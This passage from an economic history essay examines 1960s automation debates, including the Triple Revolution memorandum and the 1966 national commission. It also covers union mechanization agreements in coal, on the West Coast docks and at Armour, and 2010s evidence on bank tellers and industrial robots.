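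That is only suggestive, because the group was shrinking and fewer of its members would have had jobs in any case. Workers with eight years of schooling or less made up 38 percent of the adult labor force in 1952 and 23 percent in 1965, as older people retired and younger ones stayed in school longer. The share of adults in the labor force rose in the late 1960s, mainly because more women took jobs, while men's participation continued to fall. The men missing from the labor force are a good reason to look beyond the unemployment rate, but they don't show that the tax cut failed.

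Unemployment rose again in the 1970s, and in 1978 the Council's chairman said that government policy had to target specific structural problems. The rate was then 5.7 percent, almost the same as when Heller testified. Killingsworth saw this as a vindication, though he accepted that high unemployment alone did not prove him right. A severe recession and the arrival of many young workers had also pushed up the rate.

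### The Triple Revolution memorandum

In March 1964, a month after the tax cut, the White House received the period's strongest warning about automation. It came from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of 35 mostly left-wing writers, academics and activists that included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner, the poverty writer Michael Harrington, a union president and an auto worker. Its memorandum described revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", but most of it was about cybernation, by which the committee meant the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

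"The Triple Revolution" argued that the new machines had "almost unlimited productive capacity" and needed less and less human labor. Because most people need jobs to buy goods, it warned, the economy would produce more than it could sell and leave a growing class of people with neither work nor income. It predicted "no significant job creation" by private companies and called promises of jobs "a cruel and dangerous hoax" on Black and white workers whose age or poor education made them vulnerable to being replaced by machines.

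"The Triple Revolution" proposed giving every individual and family "an adequate income as a matter of right". Until then, it called on the government to train an extra 100,000 teachers a year, spend at least $2 billion a year on public works, and support the building of up to a million low-cost homes a year. It also suggested using licenses to regulate the speed of cybernation. Two signers, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, disagreed with this transitional program because they thought machines would take the new jobs too.

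The forecast about private employment failed almost immediately. Private payrolls grew by more than nine million jobs between 1964 and 1969. The committee had based its prediction on the years 1957 to 1962, when by its count private industry created only about 200,000 of 4.3 million new jobs "through its own efforts". That period was a poor guide to the years ahead because it began near the top of a boom and included two recessions.

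The committee also read too much into three years of productivity figures. Output per hour had risen by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, and the committee expected this growth to accelerate. At 3.5 percent a year, output per hour doubles in 20 years, which is fast but far from unlimited. Growth instead slowed later in the 1960s and fell to about half its earlier rate after 1973.

The signers also said that Black unemployment could not be expected to drop substantially. The rate for nonwhite workers fell from 9.8 percent in 1964 to about 6.4 percent in 1969. But it was still about twice the rate for white workers, so the signers' complaint about unequal treatment was much more accurate than their forecast.

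Some of the signers' economics was sounder. Like Killingsworth, they argued that the official unemployment count missed people who had given up looking for work, and they estimated that more than eight million people wanted jobs, twice the official figure. One signer, the union economist Ben Seligman, argued in Commentary's *Automation and the State* that cars, steel, food processing and clothing were mature industries, whose sales were unlikely to grow enough to replace the lost jobs. Bessen later used much the same reasoning to explain the decline in manufacturing jobs. But Seligman underestimated how many jobs would appear elsewhere.

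The White House reply was polite and noncommittal. An assistant to Johnson wrote that the president had already declared war on poverty and asked Congress for a commission on technological change.

### The commission's members and methods

The idea of a commission came partly from Congress. Senator Jacob Javits of New York proposed one in July 1963, when unemployment was above 5 percent, and other senators followed with their own bills. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes a growing "automation panic" among the press and the public, and interest groups that demanded action but disagreed about what to do. In August 1964 Johnson signed a law creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress.

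Congress asked the commission to assess the pace of technological change and its effects on jobs over the next ten years, to find unmet human needs that technology could help meet, and to recommend laws and policies, including ways to share the costs borne by displaced workers. The commission had about a year. Johnson appointed 14 members, with Howard Bowen, an economist and president of the University of Iowa, as chairman. Reuther and Joseph Beirne, who had both made pessimistic forecasts to Congress in 1955, represented labor with Albert Hayes of the machinists' union. The business members included Edwin Land of Polaroid and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendations about computers because IBM sold them. The economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell and the civil rights leader Whitney Young also served.

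The commission met for two days a month from January 1965, heard witnesses and ordered a long series of studies. It published its conclusions in February 1966 as *Technology and the American Economy*. For one study, Frank Lynn examined 20 major innovations and found that the average time from discovery to commercial use had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after the Second World War. Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations and found only a slight tendency for them to spread faster than before. The commission acknowledged that such small samples could not be conclusive, but it thought it safe to say that most discoveries likely to matter to the economy by 1976 had already reached a recognizable stage of commercial development.

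The Bureau of Labor Statistics supplied forecasts for 1975. According to The American Interest, a survey of the 36 largest industries found that 16 were unlikely to see any automation in the next decade. The commission concluded that technological change had sped up but not broken with the past. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 2 percent a year before 1947 and 3.2 percent a year since. Excluding farming, the growth rate had risen less, from 2 to 2.5 percent.

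The members therefore rejected the idea that productivity was about to make paid work obsolete. They also rejected "the other extreme view of complacency", which denied that technology was causing serious problems.

### "Technology eliminates jobs, not work"

The commission explained unemployment with much the same arithmetic that David Weintraub had used for the WPA in 1937. It expected output per hour to grow by about 2.8 percent a year and the labor force by 1.9 percent, so the economy would have to grow by about 4.7 percent a year to keep unemployment from rising. A decline in working hours of about 0.3 or 0.4 percent a year reduced the necessary growth to a little over 4 percent.

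Output grew by 2.4 percent a year between 1953 and 1960, and the commission calculated that an extra 0.4 percentage points of annual growth would have kept unemployment from rising. After 1960, growth averaged about 4.6 percent and unemployment fell. The commission blamed the earlier unemployment on "passive public policy", not the pace of technology.

This argument led to the commission's best-known sentence, "The basic fact is that technology eliminates jobs, not work." In the next sentence, the members wrote that economic policy had a "continuous obligation" to increase purchasing power as fast as productive capacity. Otherwise, they wrote, the gains from technology would go to waste in unemployment and deprivation. The claim that work would not run out depended on the government meeting that obligation. This was a demanding condition because, by the commission's own account, the economy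 had seldom if ever grown by more than 3.5 percent a year for long.

The Bureau's forecasts for 1975 assumed that government policy would hold unemployment to 3 percent. Unemployment averaged 8.5 percent that year, during a deep recession. The members had been right that machines need not cause mass unemployment, but they had been too confident that policy would prevent it.

They answered Killingsworth by comparing the labor market to a queue. Employers hire from the front, starting with the workers they consider most attractive. Education, age and racial discrimination help determine each person's place in line, while total demand determines how far back employers hire. Better schooling can move someone forward, but if total demand stays the same, someone else is left without a job.

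The commission acknowledged that displaced workers could suffer. It counted 14.1 million Americans who were unemployed at some point in 1964, compared with 3.9 million at any one time. Between a third and a half of them had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely. Farming was the worst case. Between 1947 and 1964, its output per hour rose by 5.7 percent a year while its total output rose by only 1.4 percent, and the number of farmers and farmworkers fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million. Many of those who left, the members wrote, "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto".

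### What the commission recommended

The members wanted the government to keep raising demand, which would first help the workers employers most wanted to hire, and also to create jobs for those employers were least likely to hire. They proposed 500,000 public jobs in places such as hospitals, schools and parks, at an initial cost of about $2 billion, or $4,000 a job. The program would grow over five years, and the government would become "an employer of last resort". They estimated that such work could eventually employ 5.3 million people with limited skills.

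The commission recommended a minimum income for families who could not support themselves through work. Under the welfare rules of the time, a family generally lost a dollar of benefits for every dollar it earned. The commission suggested a "negative income tax", which would pay families below a certain income and withdraw the payments more gradually. For example, if a family with no earnings received $1,500 and lost 50 cents for each dollar it earned, earning $1,000 would raise its total income to $2,000. The commission reported that existing proposals would cost between $2 billion and more than $20 billion a year. In its summary, it recommended guaranteeing a floor under family income, but in the chapter on the subject, it asked Congress only to study the negative income tax seriously.

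It also recommended 14 years of free public education, adding two years after high school, as well as extra help for disadvantaged children and opportunities for adults to retrain throughout their lives. It proposed a national computerized system for matching people with jobs, permanent help with moving costs, and a study of insurance for workers' pensions.

Reuther, Beirne and Hayes, joined by fellow members Young and Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, regretted that the report introduced these measures without a "tone of urgency", and wrote that the obstacles were essentially political. Two businessmen, Philip Sporn and Patrick Haggerty, complained that the report gave too little credit to technology, but they also wanted "vigorous programs" to help people hurt by displacement.

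Several of these measures resembled those in the Triple Revolution memorandum, although the commission had rejected the memorandum's forecast. Commission members supported an income floor because many Americans were poor and the country could afford to help them, not because they expected jobs to disappear.

### Why the recommendations were set aside

The commission had begun its work because unemployment was high, but the rate had fallen to 4.0 percent when the members finished writing and was 3.8 percent when they published. Officials had started to worry about labor shortages and inflation instead. The members warned that the country should not be "lulled into forgetfulness" by a temporary need for military spending.

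The war also competed for money, costing about $20 billion a year by fiscal 1967, ten times the proposed first-year budget for public jobs. Johnson asked for a tax increase in 1967, and Congress agreed in 1968 only in exchange for spending cuts. Democrats had also lost 47 House seats in November 1966. An article excerpted by the history website Bunk attributes the fate of the recommendations to "economic shifts and political caution," an explanation supported by the budget figures and the election.

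The commission's reasoning may also have weakened its case. It had found that automation was not the main cause of unemployment, so politicians who had wanted a commission because they feared automation had less reason to act on its proposals. Supporters of the income floor and public jobs now had to argue for them as measures against poverty. The report's 20 numbered conclusions also covered subjects as far from automation as water pollution and building codes.

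But there is little evidence that the famous sentence persuaded lawmakers to do nothing, and several of the ideas came back. Congress paid for public jobs in 1971, after unemployment had risen, expanded them later in the decade, and ended the program in the early 1980s. Their return during a slump suggests that low unemployment had done more to delay them than the commission's reassurance had. Congress created federal pension insurance in 1974. President Nixon proposed an income floor for families with children in 1969. The House passed it, but the Senate did not, because conservatives objected to its cost and its effect on work, and some liberals thought the payments were too low. The income floor therefore does not count as a *foreclosed policy*.

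The commission's sentence was easier to remember than its program. It was short, the next three years seemed to confirm it, and people could quote it without committing to any spending. Some still quote it that way in arguments about AI. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the economics behind it was already familiar and was more surprised by what the report left out. In 2014, Conversable Economist found the commission's description of the problem quite modern but its policies "fairly extreme" by contemporary standards.

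The national debate about automation faded soon after the report. According to The American Interest, Vietnam, civil rights and later the environment replaced it, and little debate remained when automation began to heavily damage American industry after the 1973–1974 recession. Politicians mostly blamed foreign competition for the lost factory jobs.

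## Union agreements that exchanged new machines for guarantees, 1950–1972

A few union leaders bargained with employers over particular machines while politicians and economists argued about automation in general. They told their members that the machines were coming, that resistance would fail, and that the union had secured a share of the gains. Unlike Knight's pamphlets or Fairless's speech, these reassurances came with signed contracts in which employers agreed to pay money. The best-known bargains were in coal mining, on the West Coast docks and at the meatpacking company Armour.

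### Why Lewis and Bridges accepted machines

John L. Lewis, who led the United Mine Workers from 1920 to 1960, had long preferred to bargain over machines rather than resist them. At the union's 1934 convention, an Indiana local proposed "gradual removal of machinery". Price (2008), in *The Impact of the Mechanization of the Coal Mining Industry*, reports that Lewis thought the proposal would backfire and wanted miners to ask for a shorter day and better pay instead.

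By the late 1940s coal was losing customers to oil. According to *Mechanization Agreement* (David, 2024), Lewis decided to use the union's power to reorganize the industry. Machines would cut costs and force the weakest mines to close, and the large mines that survived could afford higher wages. Two biographers quoted by Price write that Lewis preferred an industry that supported 200,000 well-paid miners to one that supported 500,000 destitute ones. He knew jobs would disappear but expected the losses to be slow enough for the mining regions to absorb.

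Harry Bridges, the left-wing leader of the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), concluded that the union could not defend its work rules forever and should trade them away while employers would still pay well for them. The rules limited the size of sling loads, set the number of men in a gang and sometimes required longshoremen to handle the same cargo twice.

### The coal settlement

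In March 1950, after a strike by about 370,000 miners, the coal companies agreed to raise pay by 70 cents a day. They also raised their payments to the miners' welfare and retirement fund from 20 to 30 cents per ton of coal, as the New Zealand Press Association's *Settlement of Strike* reported. In January 1951, after ten days of secret talks and no strike, they raised pay by another $1.60 a day. By October 1952, they were paying the fund 40 cents a ton.

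In return, the union stopped opposing machines, but it did not put this in writing. David places the understanding in the 1950 contract, and Price places it in the January 1951 talks. Price found no mention of it in Lewis's letter to the members or in the amended contract, which the union's journal printed in full. The closest the journal came to mentioning it was a phrase about "increased efficiencies". Members had a written promise of wages and payments to the fund, but no promise about jobs, and their leaders had not told them what the union had given up.

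Miners who kept their jobs did well at first. In January 1952 the average soft-coal miner earned $86.99 a week, nearly $20 more than the average factory worker and more than any other major group of industrial workers. But figures from the National Mining Association's *Growth of the Bituminous Coal Mining Industry in the United States* (2016) show that the industry needed far fewer miners.

| | 1950 | 1960 |
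|---|---|---|
| Output (million tons) | 516 | 416 |
| Tons per miner per day | 6.77 | 12.83 |
| Tons per miner per year | 1,239 | 2,453 |
| Average price per ton | $4.84 | $4.69 |
| Miners | 415,582 | 169,400 |

About 246,000 coal mining jobs disappeared between 1950 and 1960. If output had stayed at its 1950 level, higher output per miner alone would have removed about 205,000 jobs, leaving about 210,000. If output per miner had not changed, the fall in sales would have removed about 80,000. Higher productivity therefore explains between two-thirds and five-sixths of the loss, depending on how one divides the overlap between the two causes. To keep everyone employed, the industry would have had to sell about twice as much coal as in 1950. That was very unlikely when the price had fallen by only 3 percent and customers were switching to other fuels.

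The agreement's own share of these job losses is harder to estimate. Machines already loaded 69 percent of underground coal in 1950. But output per miner per day rose by 30 percent in the 1940s and by 90 percent in the 1950s, so the union's cooperation probably sped up mechanization. In 1969 W. A. Boyle, by then the union's president, told a Senate committee that both sides had expected "total elimination of coal mining in America" without machines. He was defending his union's policy, and the claim is extreme, but unmechanized mines would have lost even more customers to oil.

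Boyle also claimed that mechanization had improved working conditions. Price cites a 1972 dissertation by John David, who found no downward trend in the rate of fatal accidents after 1950. Southern Exposure's *The Rise and Fall of the UMW Fund* adds that the machines raised more dust, which made the work more dangerous for the miners who remained.

### Health cards and the coal towns

The welfare fund was the union's most valuable gain. Before it existed, many miners had to use doctors chosen by the coal companies, and some men with broken backs had lain in bed for years without treatment. According to Southern Exposure, the fund had provided rehabilitation to 97,000 disabled miners by the end of 1955. It then opened ten hospitals in Kentucky, Virginia and West Virginia.

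Charging by the ton was a sensible way to finance the miners' benefit fund, because a ton dug by machine brought in as much as a ton dug by hand. At 40 cents a ton, the average working miner's output brought the fund about $556 in 1952 and $981 in 1960. But the fund also had to support people who no longer worked, and its total income fell with the industry's output. Mines without a union contract paid nothing into the fund, which gave them a price advantage. The trade magazine Coal Age reported that the union's share of soft-coal tonnage had fallen from nearly 90 percent to 70 or 75 percent by 1965, largely because of the cost of the benefits the union had won.

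In *Roark v. Lewis* (1969), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reported that the number of miners working for companies that had signed the contract fell from 321,245 in 1950 to 95,494 in 1964, while the number of pensioners rose from 27,240 to 64,658. The number of working miners per pensioner fell from about twelve to about one and a half.

On one day in 1960, Southern Exposure reports, the trustees responded by taking health cards away from 35,000 miners who had been jobless for over a year. Thousands of widows and other dependents lost theirs too. Soon after, the fund also canceled the cards of miners whose employers had failed to pay the levy. Kentucky Oral History's *Appalachia* describes how some of these men went from mine to mine in eastern Kentucky, shutting them down. In 1962 the fund put its hospitals up for sale, and a Presbyterian mission board bought them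 for $8 million, mostly with federal money.

Miners had little protection against such decisions. The pension rules of 1950, quoted in *Kosty v. Lewis*, were "subject to amendment, revocation and revision at the discretion of the Trustees". In *Kiser v. Carey* (1973), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recorded that, under a 1965 rule, the trustees refused pensions to men solely because they had not spent their last year of work with a company that had signed the contract. A miner who lost his job at a union mine and finished his career at a non-union one could therefore lose his pension. In the 1969 case, the court thought that admitting any substantial number of displaced miners might have "completely destroyed" the fund.

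Bad management later made the shortage worse. Boyle, who also chaired the fund, kept between $14 million and $75 million of its money at a bank the union controlled, in accounts that paid no interest. About 17,000 miners and widows sued, and in 1971 a federal judge ordered a new board of trustees.

The coal regions had no guarantee. West Virginia lost nearly 71,000 mining jobs between 1950 and 1960, almost 60 percent of the total. Its population fell by 7 percent while the country's grew by more than 18 percent. McDowell County, in the southern coalfield, lost 64 percent of its people between 1950 and 1990. A paper by the student antipoverty project ERAP (1963) reported that people were leaving Hazard, Kentucky, quickly, but jobs were disappearing faster, and many of the unemployed had long since used up their benefits. Price calls the agreement probably the most important reason for West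 Virginia's decline. This may overstate its effect, since the state's coal output also fell by about 17 percent during the 1950s, but Lewis was clearly wrong to expect a gradual change.

### The 1960 agreement on the docks

On October 18, 1960, the ILWU signed its agreement with the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented shipping and stevedoring employers. Both sides still had to ratify it. In November the union published a 16-page booklet, *Information and Union Comment on the 1960 Mechanization and Modernization Fund Agreement* (1960), so dockworkers could read about the exchange in a way that coal miners could not.

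*The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* (ILWU Local 19, 1960) gave employers the right to change work methods, use labor-saving devices and stop hiring men they did not need. For example, loading general cargo by hand required a gang of at least twelve, not counting a gang boss, but eight were enough if machines stowed the cargo. At the same loading speed, each man's output would rise by half. Employers could not use the new rules to impose an "onerous workload" on anyone, and men could still stop work that was unsafe.

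In exchange, the employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million they had already set aside, for a total of $29 million. Part of the money would pay for retirement, death and disability benefits. The union and employers could also agree to make older men retire early, which would leave more work for the others. The rest of the money guaranteed a minimum number of paid hours a week (35, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*).

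The agreement's main text contains no separate pledge against layoffs, and the pay guarantee applied only when the new methods, rather than a decline in trade, had reduced the available work. If the annual payments fell short, the benefits would shrink in proportion. If the union broke the agreement by stopping work, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day. The guarantee covered only "present fully registered" longshoremen and clerks, known as A men. It excluded the partly registered B men, who took the leftover work, and anyone who joined later.

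The guarantee hardly had to pay out, because Pacific trade grew in the early 1960s, partly due to the Vietnam War, and kept work plentiful. When the contract ended in 1966, $13 million remained in the fund, and the union voted to give $1,200 to each of the 10,000 full-time longshoremen. The reassurance had proved accurate for those men, but much of their security came from growing demand, as it had for the telephone operators of the 1940s. In the next contract, the union gave up the 35-hour guarantee in return for higher wages and larger retirement payments, which rose to $13,000. The timing was poor because shipping companies were about to adopt containers on a large scale.

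### The strike of 1971–72

A container is a steel box that workers can pack at an inland warehouse and a crane can lift straight onto a ship. Containers removed much of the work of moving separate crates and sacks, and let people other than longshoremen do some of what remained. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology, Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969-July 1975*, containers "sharply reduced work opportunities". In 1969 the employers agreed that ILWU members would pack and unpack containers at the docks, except those that came full from a factory. But most containers arrived already loaded, and Teamsters union members packed many of the others in warehouses.

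On July 1, 1971, about 15,000 longshoremen began the first coastwide strike in 23 years. They wanted a full week's work or pay, no further cuts in gang size, more control over container work and an end to the Mechanization and Modernization Fund. The two sides also disagreed over "steady men", skilled workers who stayed with one company instead of taking jobs through the union's dispatch hall. The employers wanted to keep choosing these men, while the union wanted the hall to assign them.

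The strike closed the ports for 134 days, with a break while a court order was in force. The settlement of February 1972 guaranteed 36 hours' pay a week to A men and 18 hours to B men. This restored and extended the promise the union had traded away in 1966. Employers also agreed to pay a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed near the ports, but in May a federal judge ruled the tax illegal.

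The employers capped their payments for the new guarantee at $5.2 million a year, or $100,000 a week. At $4.50 an hour, the 1970 rate for workers at the container stations, 36 hours came to $162. The money would therefore have supported only about 600 completely idle A men, or many more who were each a few hours short. In 1973 the two sides agreed to reduce the weekly payments whenever claims exceeded the money available, and that employers would not cut the registered workforce, which had by then fallen to about 13,000, except through normal attrition.

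Employers still use the 1960 agreement to argue for new machines. During a dispute over automating a Los Angeles terminal, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) cited it as a landmark and said that technology allows ports to grow, "benefitting all sides". The association's later page, *PMA-ILWU Contract*, cites a study in which paid hours grew more than twice as much at automated terminals as at others between 2015 and 2021. Automated terminals could have drawn cargo away from the others, so this comparison does not show how automation affected dock work as a whole.

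### Armour's automation fund

Armour promised much less in its 1959 agreement. Killingsworth's *Industrial Relations and Automation* (1962) reports that the company had just closed six plants and dismissed about 5,000 people. It also points out that automation in the strict sense had barely reached meatpacking. Armour was closing old plants to reduce excess capacity. Its production and maintenance workforce fell by about 10,000 between October 1956 and August 1959, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology, Armour and Co., 1941-67* (1966).

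The company put $500,000 into an "automation fund". A committee of union, company and neutral members would use the money to study the problem and try remedies such as retraining, but could not use it to increase severance pay. The fund amounted to $100 for each of the 5,000 people already dismissed, though its main purpose was to find ways to help those who would lose their jobs later. Time's *It's Not What Is Done but How* nevertheless presented it as a sign that industry was dealing with automation "in an enlightened way".

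Walter Reuther had asked in 1955 for companies to pay for retraining, and this was a small test of the idea. Writing in late 1961, Killingsworth thought it was too early to judge how well such measures worked. But he agreed with the committee's own progress report that collective bargaining "by itself cannot fully solve these problems" and that public policy had to play a part. Congress passed the national retraining law the next year.

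Armour stopped contributing to the fund in 1961. In its place, the unions won 90 days' notice of plant closings, with guaranteed earnings during that time, and "technological adjustment pay" for workers laid off afterwards. These individual rights were probably more useful to workers than a study. But the company could use the notice as a bargaining tool. In August 1962 it announced that it would close its Memphis plant. Within two weeks the local union had accepted lower hourly pay and given up cost-of-living increases. Armour agreed to keep the plant open until August 1964 if workers maintained their productivity.

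### What the guarantees were worth

| | Coal | West Coast docks, 1960 | Armour, 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Companies owed the levy, but trustees could change the benefits | An arbitrator could settle disputes | The committee could fund trials but only recommend contract changes |
| Coverage | Miners and families who met changing rules | Fully registered men already on the docks | Armour workers, with no individual right to aid |
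| Funding | Up to 40 cents a ton, falling with output | $29 million in total | $500,000 |

The dock agreement was the most reliable of the three because it made a definite promise to a limited number of people. The coal agreement's promise was broader, and its fund ran short when more people needed help. None of the agreements fully insured workers against a slump. The 1960 dock guarantee did not cover slumps, the coal levy raised less money during them, and Armour's fund was too small to make much difference.

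Even so, a limited written promise gave workers more protection than a public statement. AT&T spoke of retraining its operators, but few of them found other telephone jobs, and they had no contract to enforce. Dockworkers could take a dispute to an arbitrator, and the miners and widows who sued their fund won. But a written promise was reliable only as far as its terms went. Lewis's forecast of gradual change, which proved wrong, was not in the contract.

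Judging by strikes and votes, written guarantees did not secure lasting trust either. Lewis was still very popular in 1952, when the remaining miners were earning record wages. Coal Age reports that by the 1960s dozens of local unions were walking out to protest against the union, not their employers. Dockworkers ratified the 1960 agreement but went on strike in 1971, mainly over the work they were losing to containers.

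### Current and future workers

Critics object that such bargains protect current workers but hurt those who come later. The A men sold work rules that would also have benefited the next generation of longshoremen, and divided the money among themselves. B men worked on the same docks without the same protection. Attrition shifts job losses onto young people, who have no vote on the contract. The historian John Alexander Williams, quoted by Price, similarly complains that the coal agreement did nothing for "young people coming of age in the coal towns".

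Union leaders could reply that they had no power to save those future jobs. If the work rules were bound to collapse, refusing to sell them would have left both generations with nothing. The ILWU did extend the pay guarantee to B men in 1972, when it could bargain again. These are good arguments for accepting machines, but weaker ones for the way the union divided the money, since it could have spent part of the unused $13 million on B men in 1966.

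The objection is too weak for coal, where the bargain also failed to protect most of the miners who already had jobs. Employment fell so far that well under half the miners working in 1950 could have kept their jobs. A young man who left McDowell County for a factory job in Ohio may have ended up better off than a miner of fifty who stayed, lost his job and then lost his health card.

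## Bank tellers, industrial robots and the forecasts of the 2010s

By 2013 only about 11 percent of American workers belonged to a union, so few could bargain for written guarantees like those on the West Coast docks. The reassurances workers heard in the 2010s contained nothing they could enforce. These came mostly from economists, trade associations and officials, whose favorite example was the bank teller.

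In June 2011 President Barack Obama suggested that machines were one reason companies were hiring so little, citing people who used an automated teller machine (ATM) instead of a bank teller. Conversable Economist (2015) compares this remark with figures the economist James Bessen had gathered from scattered sources. The figures showed that the number of tellers had held steady or risen slightly as ATMs spread.

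### Bank tellers and cash machines

Between 1985 and 2002, the number of ATMs in the United States grew from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to econlife (2015), citing Bessen's work. In *Tellers, toil and technology*, Bessen (2015) argued that technology was moving workers into new jobs instead of replacing them. ATMs made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers. In the average urban market, Bessen wrote, the number of tellers needed to run a branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. With less cash to count, tellers also spent more time advising customers and selling them services.

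If the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13 while the number of branches grew by 43 percent, urban branches would have ended up with about 7 percent fewer tellers in total (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93). The number of branches would have had to grow by 54 percent to keep the total level. The small national rise in tellers must therefore have come from somewhere else, such as smaller towns, or from differences in years and definitions. Total American employment also grew by about 27 percent between 1985 and 2002, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce even though their number did not fall.

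ATMs were only part of the reason banks opened new branches. State governments, and then Congress in 1994, removed most of the laws that had limited where banks could open them. Without those changes, banks might have kept more of the savings from ATMs as profit.

The later figures are much worse for tellers.

| Year | Bank tellers |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 500,000 |
| 2002 | 527,000 |
| 2014 | 520,000 |
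| 2025 | 339,200 |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 |

Government forecasters expected the number of tellers to decline but badly underestimated how far it would fall. Metro reported their projection of a fall from 520,000 in 2014 to 480,000 in 2024. In 2017 they forecast a drop of around 8 percent by 2026, and Bankrate (2019) reported that a drop of that size happened within a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* page gives a 2025 figure that is 35 percent below the 2014 one, and projects a further fall of 13 percent by 2035.

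Bank branches initially survived online banking. Brookings noted that there were slightly more of them in 2017 than in 2007, and cited tellers as an example of workers who had kept their jobs alongside machines. But as mobile banking spread, many depositors realized they did not need a bank nearby, and the Richmond Fed reports that closures then jumped, especially at large banks. ATMs had taken over part of tellers' work but protected their jobs by making branches cheaper to run. Mobile banking undid that protection by giving customers less reason to visit a branch.

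Bessen's example shows that an occupation can keep its size for decades after a machine takes over one of its main tasks, provided that demand for the rest of the work grows. The next machine may still threaten the occupation, and telephone operators had already followed a similar path. In August 2026, an article in Fortune still used the example, saying that teller employment was broadly stable from 1980 to 2010 and that ATMs posed little threat to a mid-career teller in the 1980s. That is fair, since a teller who was 40 in 1985 turned 65 in 2010. But a teller who started at 25 in 2010 was only 40 in 2025, when nearly 30 percent of the jobs had gone, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*.

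None of these counts tracks individual tellers. The Bureau still expects about 26,800 openings a year as tellers retire or change occupations, so banks could make most of the projected cuts through attrition. The Burning Glass Institute found that teller job postings had dropped by almost two-thirds, so newcomers already have fewer openings to apply for.

### How the robot industry counted jobs

In 2011 the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot makers' trade association, promoted a study by the London consultancy Metra Martech. The Engineer's *Report points to robotics as a major driver of job creation* gave the study's main result, that one million robots had directly created close to three million jobs. The federation ordered an update in 2012. In early 2013, Robohub reports, the television program *60 Minutes* asked whether robots were hurting job growth, and people in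 the industry objected. The federation released the update that February in an announcement titled *IFR says robots will create more than two million jobs* (2013).

The updated *Positive Impact of Industrial Robots on Employment* (Gorle and Clive, 2013) credited robotics with 8 to 10 million jobs worldwide by 2008.

| Type of job | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Making and operating robots | 300,000 |
| Making products that need a robot's precision | 2–3 million |
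| Plants where robots do work in poor conditions | 150,000–300,000 |
| Industries that could not compete without robots | 2–3 million, at least half of it counted above |
| Distributing and selling the products | 3–5 million |

Leaving out half of the fourth row to avoid counting people twice gives a total of about 6.5 to 10 million. But most of the figures depend on assumed percentages, and the last row includes people who sell phones and game consoles. For the car industry, Gorle and Clive took the 10 to 12 million people who worked in it and assumed that 10 to 15 percent of those jobs would not exist without robots. They called these percentages "controversial" and acknowledged that there were "no agreed statistics". To check their conclusions, they questioned 18 experts from the federation's own membership.

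The count also includes workers at plants that would have closed without robots, but subtracts nothing when a plant that would have stayed open anyway uses robots to replace 40 welders. A large total is therefore compatible with a net loss of jobs. Gorle and Clive's own country figures show that American factory employment fell from 16.4 million in 2000 to 11.7 million in 2011, while the number of robots in use rose by 56 percent. Those figures don't establish that robots caused the decline, because imports and the recession explain much of it, and Germany added robots faster with little loss of factory jobs.

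The International Federation of Robotics also compared robot sales with jobs at American carmakers. Robohub (2016) published its figures for 2010 to 2015, when American industry installed about 135,000 robots and the car industry added 230,000 workers. In 2020 the federation reported that car employment had risen by 22 percent between 2013 and 2018, to 1,005,000, and said this contradicted research by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Both comparisons begin during the recovery from the slump in which General Motors and Chrysler went bankrupt, and neither shows that the industry had employed about 1.3 million people in 2000. Benjamin Fairless's figures for telephone operators had the same weakness.

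### Robots and local jobs in the United States and Germany

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), the research that the federation disputed, divided the country into 722 areas within which most people both live and work. It estimated each area's exposure to robots from the industries the area had before robots spread. If carmakers add 50 robots per thousand of their workers and no other industry adds any, an area with a fifth of its jobs in car plants has an exposure of 10 robots per thousand workers, and an area with a fiftieth has an exposure of 1. The paper compared how employment and wages changed in more and less exposed areas.

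A struggling industry might both buy robots and lay off workers, which would make it look as if the robots had caused the layoffs. To reduce this problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted American robot use from the growth of robots in the same industries in Europe. They also checked that the areas exposed to robots had not already been following different trends from other areas between 1970 and 1990.

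From 1990 to 2007, each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of an area's population with a job by 0.39 percentage points, and wages by 0.77 percent, relative to other areas. One robot per thousand workers is about 0.6 robots per thousand people, so a loss of 3.9 jobs per thousand people is roughly six jobs per robot. Many of these jobs were in construction, shops and personal services, which lost customers when factory workers lost their pay.

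That number does not apply to the whole country, because robots also lower prices and raise profits for people in other areas. Using an economic model to account for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated a national loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 jobs in all. They advised more caution about the national figure because it depends on more assumptions. The estimated loss is small, at about 0.3 percent of American employment. By their estimates, Chinese imports reduced local employment about two and a half times as much as robots did. When they extended the period to 2014, the effect on jobs was 40 percent smaller and the effect on wages 40 percent larger.

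Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States, but Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found no fall in total employment there between 1994 and 2014. Factories in areas exposed to robots did cut jobs, by about half as much as in the United States, but new service jobs made up for the losses. The International Federation of Robotics was right to note that German employment reached a record 44 million in 2017, but it went too far in taking this as evidence that robots had not "made a dent".

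Dauth and colleagues also followed individual German workers from job to job. Most of the adjustment came from factories hiring fewer young people, many of whom went into services or to university instead. People already working in the plants became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a better job. But those who had to leave lost a lot of earnings and did not easily recover them. Factory job losses were concentrated in areas with weaker unions, which suggests the German result may depend partly on institutions that most American workers lack.

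### Why robot users can grow while their industry shrinks

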